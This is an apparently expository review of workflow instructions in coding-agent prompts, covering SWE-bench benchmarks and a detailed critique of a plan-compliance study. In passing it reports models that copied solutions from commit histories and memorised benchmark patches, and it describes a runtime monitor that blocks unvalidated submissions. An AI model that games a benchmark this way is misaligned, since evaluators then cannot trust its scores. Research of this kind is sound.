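# Workflow instructions in the system prompts of coding agents: what they change and how the change is measured

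## What workflow instructions are and how an agent receives them

A coding agent is a language model that repeatedly issues a command, reads the result and decides the next step until it submits a code change. The companies and researchers who deploy such agents put standing instructions before the task. These often include a procedure, such as reproducing the bug, fixing it, and running the tests before finishing. A workflow instruction is the part of a prompt that prescribes steps or their order. The term excludes guidance on tone, tool syntax and facts about the code.

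The procedures look sensible because they describe what a careful engineer does. Researchers need experiments to find out whether an agent works differently with such a text in its prompt, whether it then solves more tasks, and how much the extra work costs. They have to check each of these separately, since an agent can work differently without solving more tasks. To follow the experiments, it helps to know how the text reaches the model and how researchers score an agent's work.

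### One small bug and the loop around it

Django, a Python web framework, once had a bug in its username validation. The pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$` was supposed to allow only letters, digits and a few symbols, but in Python `$` also matches just before a newline at the end of a string, so a username with a trailing newline got through. The fix replaces `$` in two places in one file with `\Z`, which matches only at the end of the string.

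An agent might handle this bug as follows. The model receives the bug report and requests a text search for the validator's name. The program around the model runs the search and returns a file path. The model requests the file, finds the pattern, and writes and runs a short script, which shows that Django accepts a name ending in a newline. The model then edits the two lines, reruns the script, runs Django's existing tests for user accounts, and signals that it has finished.

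This run has four phases: navigation, reproduction, patching and validation. Before fixing the reported bug, the agent writes a reproduction test, a script that fails because of the bug. The existing tests guard against regressions, which are tests that passed before the change and fail after it.

The program around the model is the harness (some papers call it a scaffold). It can be very small. Valente (2026), in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, built a teaching agent called Ark whose whole loop takes 18 lines of Python. On each pass, the harness prompts the model for one tool request, runs the tool, and appends the request and the tool's output to a record. Ark's model can list files, read a file, search for text, run the tests, or finish. The loop ends when the model finishes or the harness reaches a fixed limit on passes.

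The model keeps nothing between requests, so the harness rebuilds the context each time from the system prompt, the task and the record so far. The system prompt is the operator's standing text, and the model receives it at every step. Ark's has 33 lines, more than its loop. Much of it specifies the reply format, the tools and the permitted file paths. A few lines are workflow instructions: read every file before modifying it, run the tests when the task is to fix something, and do not finish without enough information. Valente started with a 13-line prompt and added the rule about reading after noticing that the model sometimes produced patches for files it had never opened. Many workflow instructions were probably added the same way, each in response to an observed failure.

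The full record of a run is its trajectory. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, write it as τ = (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …), where aᵢ is the model's output at step i (reasoning and tool call together) and oᵢ is what the tool returned. The probability of a trajectory is then a product with one factor per step. With the system prompt s written out beside the task q, it reads:

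p(τ | s, q) = ∏ᵢ π(aᵢ | s, q, a₁, o₁, …, aᵢ₋₁, oᵢ₋₁)

Here π is the model, and s contains the workflow instruction. The instruction appears in every factor, so it can influence every step, but it appears alongside the bug report, the file contents and everything the model has already written.

### What the instructions look like

One widely used text comes from mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately small agent by the Princeton team that also built the SWE-bench benchmark. Its agent class takes about 100 lines of Python, according to the project description, *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*. The recommended workflow has six steps, here in paraphrase:

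1. Find and read the relevant files.
2. Write a script that reproduces the issue.
3. Edit the source code.
4. Run the script again to check the fix.
5. Test edge cases.
6. Submit.

In the version of the loop that EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, copied from mini-SWE-agent's benchmark configuration, the model submits its patch by printing a set phrase followed by the patch. SWE-agent, an older and larger agent from the same group as mini-SWE-agent, uses nearly the same list of steps but omits the last one.

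OpenHands, an open-source agent platform, has a much longer text for SWE-bench. The version that Sun and colleagues adopted has eight phases: reading, running, exploration, test creation, fix analysis, fix implementation, verification and final review. Most have several numbered sub-steps. Test creation comes "before implementing any fix" and includes looking at the repository's existing tests, writing a minimal script, running it and adjusting it. Fix implementation has a single sub-step about making minimal, focused changes. The last two phases are for checking, and the final review ends with the instruction "If any tests fail, revise your implementation until all tests pass".

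The two texts prescribe the same order of work but differ in how much they leave to the agent's discretion. They also differ in what an observer could verify. Running a reproduction script leaves a command in the trajectory. In the fix-analysis phase, the model is told to "state clearly" five things, which it can do in a paragraph of prose, but it can also think the same thoughts without writing them down.

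Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LITA*, object to both texts as unfair for measuring what models can do unaided. They argue that the OpenHands prompt in effect tells the model how to solve SWE-bench problems, and that mini-SWE-agent's handcrafted rules partly encode solutions. If they are right, these instructions help models solve the problems.

A third text contains nearly the opposite advice. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on shortening an agent's history when it grows too long, prints the system prompt used for SWE-bench. The paper describes the prompt as following OpenHands, but the section on submission includes the line "You have a fixed step budget; spend it on edits, not verification", and adds that more tests after a plausible fix waste budget. Under these instructions, the model should keep editing only if its diff is empty or clearly inadequate. This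 is in tension with the prompt's opening, which asks for a thorough, methodical assistant that puts quality above speed.

Chen and colleagues did not test this wording against another, so it would be unfair to treat it as a finding. It does show how unsettled the practice is. Chen and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both ran the open-weight model Seed-OSS-36B on the same benchmark, but one team instructed the model to check its work in two phases after the edit, and the other advised it not to. Their scores don't show which approach was better, because the harnesses and context limits also differed.

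Not every harness puts its workflow instructions in the system prompt. In mini-SWE-agent, they are in the template for the first user message, which also contains the task. In both cases, the instructions stay near the start of the context and the harness resends them with every request. But a model may give a system message more weight than a user message, so an experiment that moves the instructions from one to the other may also change how closely the model follows them.

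### Why the text is only advice

Nothing in the loop forces the model to follow the list. The system prompt makes some actions more likely and others less likely, but it rules out none. If the model reads the Django validator and immediately outputs the two-line edit, the harness applies the edit and the run continues without a reproduction script. Skipping the script might be reasonable for a bug this small.

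Workflow instructions may also have less effect as a run goes on. Sun and colleagues warn that a model's ability to follow instructions may drop as its context expands, and a trajectory on a real task can fill tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Many harnesses then replace the history with a summary, which can omit instructions. Chen and colleagues give a case in which the task was to remove calls to a function from one file and leave a second file alone. The summary changed this to removing the function everywhere, and the agent did so, which broke the code. The lost instruction was a limit on scope rather than a workflow instruction, but a summary could drop an instruction to rerun a particular script in the same way.

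The harness requires an enforced step or carries it out itself, unlike a step that is only written in the prompt. Ark uses both. Its limit on passes and its final checks on a patch are code. If the model asks to finish and the handler returns no result, the loop runs again. The rule about reading files before editing them is a sentence in the prompt, but it could also be code. Ark's record already lists every file the model has read, so a few lines could check the patch against that list and reject it if it edits an unread file. The rule would then hold in every run, whether or not the model followed the instruction.

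A harness that enforces a workflow instruction can check that a script exists, that it failed before the edit and that it passed afterwards, but it can't easily check that the script tests the reported bug rather than something related.

In the most constrained systems, people fix the whole sequence of stages in advance and the model only fills in each one. Dai and colleagues put Agentless and Aider in this group. They compared Aider with two harnesses that let the model choose its own steps, OpenHands and their own Lita, on programming exercises in several languages. Claude Opus 4 solved 70.7% of the exercises within two test runs under Aider, 52.3% in OpenHands and 38.2% in Lita. GPT-5 solved 86.0%, 88.5% and 85.1%, respectively. When Opus 4 had 50 turns instead of two test runs, it passed 95% in both OpenHands and Lita. The fixed procedure was therefore associated with more early success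 for Opus 4 but made little difference for GPT-5. The harnesses also differed in their tools and editing formats, which may explain some of the gap.

### SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

To measure whether a workflow helps, most of this research judges the agent's patches with SWE-bench or a benchmark derived from it. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, pairs resolved issues from 12 open-source Python projects with the human-written changes that fixed them. The agent gets the issue text and the repository as it stood before the fix, but not the tests that will grade its patch.

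The hidden tests come in two sets. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed; for the Django bug, such a test would check that a name with a trailing newline produces an error. The other set passes before the change and must still pass after it. A task counts as solved only if all the tests pass, and the resolution rate is the share of tasks solved. In Sun and colleagues' setup, once the agent finishes, the harness applies its diff in a fresh copy of the environment and runs the tests there. The grade depends only on that diff, so an agent that reproduced the bug, considered edge cases and reran everything gets the same mark as one that guessed the correct two-line fix.

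OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. To build it, software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original SWE-bench tasks, with three engineers on each task, and kept 500 that seemed sound. The tasks are mostly short. Sun and colleagues count 194 with an estimated completion time of at most 15 minutes for a person, and only 45 with an estimate of an hour or more, based on the benchmark's time estimates.

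On 23 February 2026 OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, one of which is faulty grading. Engineers audited 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the issue never mentioned. For example, the tests for one task from the code checker pylint import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never names, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. OpenAI audited only these hard tasks, and the flawed ones it found make up about 16% of all 500 tasks in the benchmark.

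The other reason was contamination, meaning that the models had been trained on the tasks and their solutions. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce a human-written fix, or details of one, from memory. Gemini could give the issue and the patch for one Django task, the username bug described above, from the task's identifier alone. This is a problem for research on workflows because a model that has memorized the patch gains little from reproducing the bug, so a contaminated task can hide the benefit of a useful procedure.

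OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in its place. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 actively maintained repositories, divided into public, held-out and commercial sets. Many of the tasks require changes to several files and would take a professional hours or days. The public set has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript (Center for AI Safety, *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*). Models at first scored below 45%.

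The recommendation lasted until July 2026. By then the best score on the public set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and a new audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated pipeline had flagged 200 of the 731 tasks, and human reviewers had flagged 249. The rankings firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Laboratories still cite both benchmarks, sometimes with a footnote about memorisation. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) adds that OpenAI never published its labels for individual tasks, so outsiders can't simply exclude the broken ones.

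Bad tasks damage a comparison of two prompts less than they damage an absolute score, since both prompts face the same tasks. *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) provides some support for this. Ding audited SWE-Milestone, a related benchmark, and found that 25 of its 98 milestones had a test that depended on a name or path nobody could infer from the description. Removing the affected tests shifted scores within repositories but didn't change the ranking of agents.

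Faulty tasks still shrink the measured effect of a workflow. If no honest patch can pass 30% of the tasks, a workflow that adds 5 points on the sound tasks will add only 3.5 points overall. OpenAI also found that some of Pro's tests check so little that incomplete fixes pass. On those tasks, an agent gains no points by testing its work more carefully.

### Behaviour, outcome and cost

Adding a line such as "write a reproduction script before editing" to a prompt can change an agent's behaviour, meaning whether it now writes the script. Trajectories show this directly, and researchers have turned such observations into plan compliance scores, which rate how far a run contains the prescribed phases, in order, and no others. The line can also change the outcome, which is the share of tasks solved. A change in either one does not guarantee a change in the other. For example, an agent may write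 the script every time and fix the same bugs it would have fixed without the instruction.

The cleanest test of an outcome is a paired comparison, in which the same model attempts the same tasks under two prompts and the researcher counts the tasks whose result differs. Suppose that, out of 500 tasks, the model solves 36 only with the new prompt and 24 only with the old one. The new prompt is 2.4 points ahead. But models sample their outputs, so results can also differ between two runs of the same prompt. If each of the 60 differences were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in six. Differences of two or three points are therefore weak evidence unless someone repeats the runs.

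A workflow can change how many tokens and steps a run uses, how long it takes and how much money it costs. The text itself adds input tokens because the harness resends it with every request. The baseline agent of Sun and colleagues made about 50 tool calls per task in its long-context version, so a 600-token workflow would add about 30,000 input tokens to a run, though providers often charge less for repeated text. The extra steps that a workflow prompts can easily add more. One extra test run late in a trajectory could mean resending 40,000 tokens of history. The money spent can also change while the pass rate stays about the same. On the programming exercises of Dai and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 passed 95.4% in OpenHands for $588 and 96.4% in Lita for $376. Both harnesses used the same task prompts for these exercises, so the difference comes from the tools and the rest of the setup, but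 a workflow could have a similar effect.

All of these measurements have an attribution problem. When an agent with a testing instruction in its prompt tests its work, the instruction may be the cause, or the model may have learned the habit in training, partly from trajectories that already contained such steps. The trajectory looks the same in both cases. Dai and colleagues designed Lita to be free of workflows, yet they saw that stronger models often explored the directory structure before editing anything. The obvious test is to delete the instruction and see whether the behaviour goes away, but this requires a control prompt with no workflow in it, which is harder to write than one might expect. Even Lita's task prompt has a part on how the agent could validate its solution.

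## One repair plan in eight versions, tested on 21,120 runs

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) tested four models in SWE-agent with and without its standard repair plan. They also removed single steps from the plan, added steps, moved one, and repeated the whole plan in the middle of runs. They conclude that the standard plan helps agents fix bugs, that a bad plan is worse than no plan, and that reminding agents of the plan helps further. Their data support the first conclusion better than the other two.

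### The eight plans and how often each one ran

SWE-agent's plan has five short lines, which Liu and colleagues group into four phases: navigation (N), reproduction (R), patching (P) and validation (V). They kept the rest of the harness at its default settings while changing the plan.

| Setting | Prescribed phases | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | N, R, P, V | none |
| No plan | none | the whole plan removed |
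| No reproduction | N, P, V | one phase cut |
| No validation | N, R, P | one phase cut |
| Regression tests | existing tests, N, R, P, V, existing tests | run the repository's own tests first and last |
| Summary | N, R, P, V, summary | describe the changes before submitting |
| Reordered | N, P, R, V | reproduction moved to after the patch |
| Reminders | N, R, P, V | the standard plan inserted again every five steps |

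In the no-plan setting, the model still got the issue and a general request to change the code to meet the issue's requirements. All the other plans kept navigation and patching, since agents do both anyway. The two added steps are sensible when fixing a bug. Liu and colleagues avoided irrelevant additions because a model that did badly with one might only be reacting to an incoherent prompt.

The models were GPT-5 mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI; DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight general model; DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model; and Devstral-small, a small coding model from Mistral. Each model attempted 497 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 31 from SWE-bench Pro.

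The 21,120 runs come to ten per model and task (528 × 4 × 10). Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times to measure random variation. That leaves seven runs for the seven modified plans, so each of those apparently ran only once per model and task. In their discussion of validity, they write that they repeated each experiment three times, but this would have taken more than 50,000 runs.

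### From commands to phases

A trajectory records commands, so someone has to assign each command to a phase. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had already worked out a method in *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*. They turn each run into a graph called a Graphectory. Every distinct action is a node, and an arrow joins each action to the one that came next. A second kind of edge links a place in the code to one inside it, such as a directory to a file. If an agent repeats an action, the arrows form a loop. If it opens a file, returns to the parent directory and tries another folder, the arrows run against the containment edges. Counts of nodes, arrows and loops measure how much the agent did, but not whether it was useful.

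Writing the phases in order gives a string called the Langutory. The 2025 version has three letters: L for localization (finding the bug), P for patching and V for validation. On one Django task, SWE-agent with Devstral-small produced L₅P₅LPV, meaning five localization actions, five edits, another look at the code, another edit and a test. With DeepSeek-V3 it produced L₆P. It located the bug in six actions, made one edit and submitted without running anything. Both patches passed the hidden tests.

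To build the mapping, two of the authors and GPT-5 labelled the available actions independently, and the two people discussed every disagreement. Some commands fit only one phase. For the others, the label depends on whether the command concerns a test file and whether the agent has already edited the source:

- Creating or editing a source file counts as patching.
- Creating or editing a test file counts as localization before the first patch and as validation after it.
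- Reading and searching count as localization, except that reading a test file after a patch counts as validation.
- Running Python or the test runner counts as localization before the first patch and as validation after it.

Whatever remains, such as the command that submits the patch, gets the label "general".

For the plan study, the team divided localization into navigation and reproduction, and separated tests written by the agent from tests already in the repository. They checked the mapping on 320 actions and got a kappa of 0.99. Kappa measures agreement between labels beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement, so mislabelled commands probably explain very little of the results. Even a correct label can be uninformative, because the rules are based on the kind and timing of a command, and a script that an agent runs before its first edit may have little to do with the reported bug.

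### The compliance score

The Graphectory paper already included a yes-or-no check on plans. L₅P₅LPV complies with "locate, patch, validate" because revisiting a phase is allowed, and L₆P violates it because validation is missing. The plan study replaces this with a score between 0 and 1. Let Φ be the set of phases in the plan, m the number of them, and S the set of phases that occur in the run. The score combines three ratios:

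Plan phase compliance: PPC = |Φ ∩ S| / |Φ|

Plan order compliance: POC = LIS(i₁, …, iₘ) / m

Plan phase fidelity: PPF = |Φ| / |Φ ∪ S|

PPC is the share of the planned phases that occur at all. In POC, iₖ is the position at which the k-th planned phase first occurs. LIS is the length of the longest increasing subsequence, which here is the largest number of phases whose first occurrences follow the planned order. PPF drops when the run contains kinds of phases that the plan doesn't mention. Plan compliance is the geometric mean of the three:

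PC = (PPC · POC · PPF)^(1/3)

In one published example, the agent starts writing reproduction scripts before it has looked at the code. In the planned order of navigation, reproduction, patch and validation, the phases first occur at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing subsequence has three members (1, 8, 10), so POC is 3/4. All four phases occur and no others do, so PPC and PPF are both 1, and PC is the cube root of 0.75, about 0.91. In another example, the agent only navigates and patches, so PPC and POC are both 2/4, PPF is 1, and PC is the cube root of 0.25, about 0.63.

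Skipping a phase lowers both PPC and POC, so it lowers the score more than doing a phase out of order. An otherwise perfect run scores 0.83 if it skips one of the four phases and 0.93 if it adds one kind of step from outside the plan.

The score does not measure how well the agent carried out a phase. A reproduction script that never triggers the bug counts as much as a precise one, and a single quick check after the patch counts as much as an hour of testing. Only the first occurrence of each phase matters for the order, so an agent can follow the plan once and then edit blindly for fifty steps without lowering its score. An agent that stops before doing anything has an overall score of 0 but a PPF of 1, because it has done nothing outside the plan. If PPF is reported alone, that agent's fidelity looks perfect.

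*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) uses a notation that retains more of this information. Each of its 13 symbols combines an action with its result, so a clean edit differs from one that causes a syntax error, and a passing test run differs from a failing one. The notation doesn't show whether a test examines the right behaviour, but it would separate an agent that validated successfully from one that ran a failing test and submitted anyway.

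### Four models under the standard plan

The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks each model solved under the standard plan, and its average compliance on solved and on unsolved tasks.

| Model | Solved | PC, solved | PC, unsolved | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56.3% | 0.75 | 0.77 | often skips reproduction, runs existing tests |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.4% | 0.83 | 0.81 | skips or reorders phases, rarely adds any |
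| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.4% | 0.76 | 0.72 | skips phases and sometimes reproduces before navigating |
| Devstral-small | 64.8% | 0.92 | 0.90 | all four phases in order, plus existing tests |

Only Devstral-small reproduced bugs with any consistency. Its score of 0.92 is almost exactly what a run gets for completing the whole plan and adding one other kind of step. Its extra step was running the repository's existing tests, so it loses points for good practice that the plan doesn't require. Liu and colleagues also notice this and take it as a sign that the standard plan is incomplete.

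GPT-5 mini's behaviour seems to depend on the task. When the issue text largely reveals where the bug is, the model tends to go straight from reading to patching. Its runs contained an average of 85% of the planned phases on the hard tasks it solved, compared with 72% on the easy tasks it solved. Liu and colleagues describe this as adapting the plan to the problem. That may be right, but the average was only 62% on the hard tasks it failed, and few tasks in the benchmark are rated hard.

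The models' runs also differed a lot in length. Devstral-small averaged 86 distinct actions and 179 transitions between actions per run. GPT-5 mini averaged 38 and 49, and both DeepSeek models averaged about 15 and fewer than 30. These counts had almost no correlation with compliance (r of at most 0.2), so a long run doesn't necessarily follow the plan.

### Compliance and success

Liu and colleagues report that following the plan helps all four agents solve more issues, but their statistics support a weaker claim. Three of the models were on average more compliant on the tasks they solved, but the difference was statistically significant only for Devstral-small (p = 0.00001) and DeepSeek-R1 (p = 0.032), not for DeepSeek-V3 (p = 0.60). GPT-5 mini was slightly more compliant on the tasks it failed (p = 0.285). Even the significant differences were small, at 0.02 for Devstral-small and 0.04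 for DeepSeek-R1.

A larger gap wouldn't show that compliance causes success either. A hard task may lead an agent both to abandon the plan and to fail. A run that ends early for a technical reason will miss phases and fail regardless of the plan.

Mehtiyev and Assunção found that a well-known result reversed when they controlled for this kind of confounding. They analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified. Every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by between 14% and 112%, largely because hard tasks take longer. When they compared different agents on the same task, the successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for the failed runs. This comparison covered the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't. The correlation between compliance and success may also reverse in a comparison within tasks, or it may survive.

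They also found that agents that waited longer before their first edit solved more tasks (a rank correlation of 0.68), as did agents that spent more of their steps on validation (0.50). This fits the idea behind the standard plan, but the 19 agents use different models, and a better model may both read more before editing and write better patches. The correlations therefore don't show that a weak model will improve if the prompt makes it wait.

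The plan variants avoid this particular problem, because the experimenters choose which plan each run gets.

### What happened without a plan

Even without a plan, most Devstral-small runs went through navigation, reproduction, patching and validation in that order, with some other steps in between. GPT-5 mini followed much of the same sequence but often skipped reproduction. The two DeepSeek models mostly read the code, patched it and stopped. Liu and colleagues attribute these patterns to training, which is plausible since the prompt no longer contained a plan.

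All four models solved fewer tasks without the plan. The drop was minor for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, which already worked much as the plan prescribes, and larger for the DeepSeek models, particularly DeepSeek-R1. Most of the tasks that a model solved only with the plan were of medium difficulty. DeepSeek-R1 had followed the plan less closely than Devstral-small, yet removing it hurt DeepSeek-R1 far more. Liu and colleagues suggest that a plan can keep a model's reasoning on course even if the model doesn't carry out all the steps. The DeepSeek runs were shorter without the plan, which they interpret as the models settling on an answer too early.

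It is tempting to read the small drop for Devstral-small as a sign that the model pays little attention to its prompt. Li, Ning and Kong (2026), in *The Default Trap*, show why this inference fails. They gave models customer-service and application tasks in which the agent could look up either of two records first, A or B, and wrote one plan for each order. In their retail tasks, one model started with A in 90.9% of runs under the A-first plan, in 84.9% without a plan, and in 0.3% under the B-first plan. Removing the A-first plan changed the model's choice by only 6 points, but swapping it for the B-first plan changed it by almost 91. With p for the probability of starting with A, the two effects are related by a simple identity:

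p(A plan) − p(B plan) = [p(A plan) − p(no plan)] + [p(no plan) − p(B plan)]

If the plan matches what the model would do anyway, the first bracket is small however large the second is. Comparing against a no-plan run measures how much the plan adds to the model's default behavior. Testing whether the model would follow a plan that goes against that default requires another experiment. Li and colleagues also let agents complete whole tasks under such plans. Compared with no plan, success changed by −19.4 to +8.3 points, and in the retail and airline tasks every confidence interval included zero. So even plans that strongly affected which record the model read first did not reliably change whether it completed the task.

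### Bugs that agents fixed only without the plan

Without the plan, each model also solved some tasks that it had failed with the plan. DeepSeek-V3 solved 23 such tasks, DeepSeek-R1 11, Devstral-small 28 and GPT-5 mini 34. Many of these could be luck, so Liu and colleagues compared them with the repeated standard runs and kept only 4, 7, 16 and 4, respectively, as stable.

Liu and colleagues read these cases and found a common pattern. The plan requires a reproduction test, which is difficult to write correctly. The model wrote a faulty test, changed its patch to satisfy the test, saw another failure and repeated the cycle without making progress. In the no-plan run, the same model skipped the test and wrote the correct patch straight away. They also suggest that the model may have memorized the patch from its training data, and that following the plan led it away from that answer. This is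 hard to rule out, given how easily newer models reproduced SWE-bench fixes in OpenAI's audit.

The mechanism is believable, but the counts do little to establish how often it happens. Over the three standard runs, which all used the same plan, the outcome varied on 96 of 497 tasks for GPT-5 mini, 174 for DeepSeek-V3, 189 for Devstral-small and 210 for DeepSeek-R1. Each of these tasks has different outcomes in exactly two of the three possible pairs of runs. On average, then, outcomes differed between two runs on 64 tasks for GPT-5 mini, 116 for DeepSeek-V3, 126 for Devstral-small and 140 for DeepSeek-R1. If deleting the plan had no effect on GPT-5 mini, about half of the 64 tasks, or 32, would still be solved only without it, and the observed number is 34.

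The stable cases have the same weakness. "Stable" here seems to mean that a model failed a task in all three standard runs and solved it in its one run without a plan. If a model solves a task half the time under any prompt, three runs produce a mixed record with probability 3/4, and three failures followed by a success have probability 1/16. Chance alone would therefore produce about one false "stable" win for every twelve tasks with a mixed record. The expected number of false wins is 8 for GPT-5 mini, 14 or 15 for DeepSeek-V3, 16 for Devstral-small, and 17 or 18 for DeepSeek-R1. The actual counts are all at or below these numbers. The estimate is rough because success probabilities vary between tasks, but chance might account for all 31 combinations of model and task on the stable list. Running each combination ten more times with the plan and ten more times without it would settle the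 question, and would take 620 runs.

Liu and colleagues compared the three standard runs with McNemar's test, which checks whether the tasks solved only in one run outnumber the tasks solved only in the other. They found significant differences and took these as confirmation that agents are nondeterministic. But random sampling mainly changes *which* tasks a model solves and shouldn't often produce a significant difference in *how many*. The differences suggest that something besides the random draws changed between runs, perhaps the service through which the model ran. If so, the same thing could have affected any of the modified plans, and with one run each there is no way to tell.

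### Is a bad plan worse than none?

Liu and colleagues conclude from the two plans with a missing phase that an incomplete plan hurts agents more than having no plan.

The most dramatic evidence for this comes from DeepSeek-R1, but it should probably not count. Under the plan without reproduction, the model produced malformed tool calls on 349 of the 497 tasks. It wrote its commands as ordinary text instead of in the format that SWE-agent expects, the harness returned errors, and the run eventually ended. That left 148 tasks. Even if the model had solved all of them, its total would have fallen well below the roughly 196 it solved under the standard plan, unless some of the broken runs still produced a correct patch.

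The results from the summary plan make it unlikely that the missing phase was the cause. That plan contains all four standard phases and only adds a description of the changes at the end. The other three models hardly reacted to it, but DeepSeek-R1 made malformed tool calls on 413 tasks. A request that applies only at the end of a run seems unlikely to make a model lose the ability to call tools. Liu and colleagues suggest that even harmless additions can destabilise this model, and also mention its training for short-term reward. A change in how the model was served would also explain the pattern. In the Graphectory paper, Liu and colleagues had already noticed that many DeepSeek-R1 runs with the default prompts ended early because of wrongly formatted responses. DeepSeek-R1 was also the least repeatable of the four models under the standard plan, which is consistent with an intermittent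 formatting problem.

The trouble also distorts DeepSeek-R1's compliance scores. In its failed runs under the plan without reproduction, the model completed on average fewer than half of the three remaining phases, yet its fidelity rose to 0.98 because it did so little.

Without DeepSeek-R1, the results still support a weaker version of the claim. GPT-5 mini did only slightly worse without a plan but much worse with a plan that lacked validation, apparently because it relies on checks to catch its own bad patches. Devstral-small also did only slightly worse without a plan, and noticeably worse with a plan that lacked reproduction. DeepSeek-V3 fits the claim less well. It did worse without the reproduction phase, but removing validation, which it tends to skip anyway, made only a slight difference.

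The first two models reproduced bugs more consistently with no plan than with a plan that listed everything except reproduction. A reasonable explanation is that a model given a list of steps may take the list to be complete and suppress something it would have done by habit. If this holds up, it is a concern for people who write partial workflows, since an operator who lists three steps may not have meant to discourage a fourth. Confirming it would require repeated runs but shouldn't take much work, since the effect concerns two models and one missing phase each.

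Devstral-small still often reproduced bugs under the reduced plan, which no longer included that step, so its compliance on solved tasks fell from 0.92 to 0.80. Compliance scores from different plans are therefore hard to compare, since a model can work the same way under both and get different scores.

### Longer plans and a different order

Telling the models to run the repository's existing tests at the start and end made little difference to the two that already ran them. GPT-5 mini ran them at the beginning and again after checking its own tests, as the plan specified, while Devstral-small explored the code first. The small drops in their success rates are probably noise. DeepSeek-V3 did worse. A full test suite can produce pages of output, much of it about missing packages and unrelated failures, and DeepSeek-V3 started working on the test environment instead of the bug.

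None of the extended plans brought a clear improvement, so Liu and colleagues overstate the benefit when they conclude that an extra phase helps only if the model would naturally do it. The evidence fits a narrower claim, that a step producing a lot of text early in the run can distract a weaker model, while a short step at the end mostly can't. DeepSeek-R1's tool calls failed here too, so its result isn't evidence either way.

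The reordered plan is the study's closest match to the opposing plans of Li and colleagues, because it asks for an order that a model like Devstral-small wouldn't choose. Devstral-small kept its own order despite the instruction. Its order score on solved tasks was 0.75, exactly what a run gets for doing all four phases with reproduction still ahead of the patch. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, by contrast, models nearly always followed the plan's order in the retail and airline tasks. The likely reason is that the order of harmless record lookups has few consequences, whereas a coding model has good reason to reproduce a bug before fixing it.

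DeepSeek-V3 followed the new order more closely and often went directly from reading to patching. It solved 196 tasks, compared with 191 under the standard plan. That difference is not meaningful, because two identical runs disagree on more than a hundred tasks. On the tasks with repeatable outcomes, the solve rate went from 38.3% to 38.0%. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small did moderately worse with the new order.

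### Reminders and alerts

Because a plan may lose influence as the context fills up, Liu and colleagues reinserted the standard plan every five steps. They report fewer violations and higher success, and recommend the method.

Compliance changed little except in DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5 mini stayed at 0.75 on solved tasks and 0.77 on unsolved ones. Devstral-small stayed at 0.92 on solved tasks and rose from 0.90 to 0.91 on unsolved ones. DeepSeek-V3 rose from 0.83 to 0.85 on solved tasks and from 0.81 to 0.83 on unsolved ones. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 0.76 to 0.71 on solved tasks and from 0.72 to 0.42 on unsolved ones. In those unsolved runs it completed about one of the four phases on average, which looks like the tool-call problem again.

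So if reminders raised the success rate, they probably didn't do it by getting agents to include more of the plan's phases. They might have improved the work inside a phase, which the score doesn't measure, or the gain might be partly luck. The theory about crowded contexts should apply most to Devstral-small, whose runs were by far the longest, but that model followed the plan almost perfectly without reminders. The theory also doesn't easily explain why DeepSeek-V3 gained a little, since its runs were so short that the plan was never far back in the context.

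Reminders add few enough tokens to be worth a better test. Mehtiyev and Assunção put SWE-agent's instructions at about 350 characters, or roughly 90 tokens. A long Devstral-small run might receive 35 reminders, which would add some 3,000 tokens to the history.

In the Graphectory paper, Liu and colleagues tried a more selective method. A monitor builds the graph while the agent works and sends a message only when it detects a possible problem, such as a large loop, a very long phase, a failed action or a departure from the plan. For example, it might tell the agent that it seems stuck in localization and should run some tests. If the agent tries to submit a patch it hasn't validated, the monitor blocks the submission and takes the run back one step.

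They tested the monitor with SWE-agent on 86 cases that had shown problems in several earlier runs. With the monitor, 94.1% of the trajectories no longer had those problems, and the resolution rate rose by 11.9% on average, ranging from 6.9% to 23.5% depending on the model. The monitor took less than ten milliseconds. This looks more promising than repeating the plan on a timer, but the published gain combines the effects of the messages and the blocked submissions, which are enforced steps.

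### The 31 tasks from SWE-bench Pro

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro to see whether the findings hold beyond one benchmark. The four models solved very few of these, so the team kept only the 31 tasks that at least one model had solved under the standard plan.

This choice favours the standard plan. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving some task, whatever the prompt. If it succeeds under the standard plan, the task enters the set with that success already recorded. Each other plan gets one attempt at the task and fails 70% of the time. The standard plan would score higher on these tasks even if all eight plans were equally good, so the success rates can't show which plan works best.

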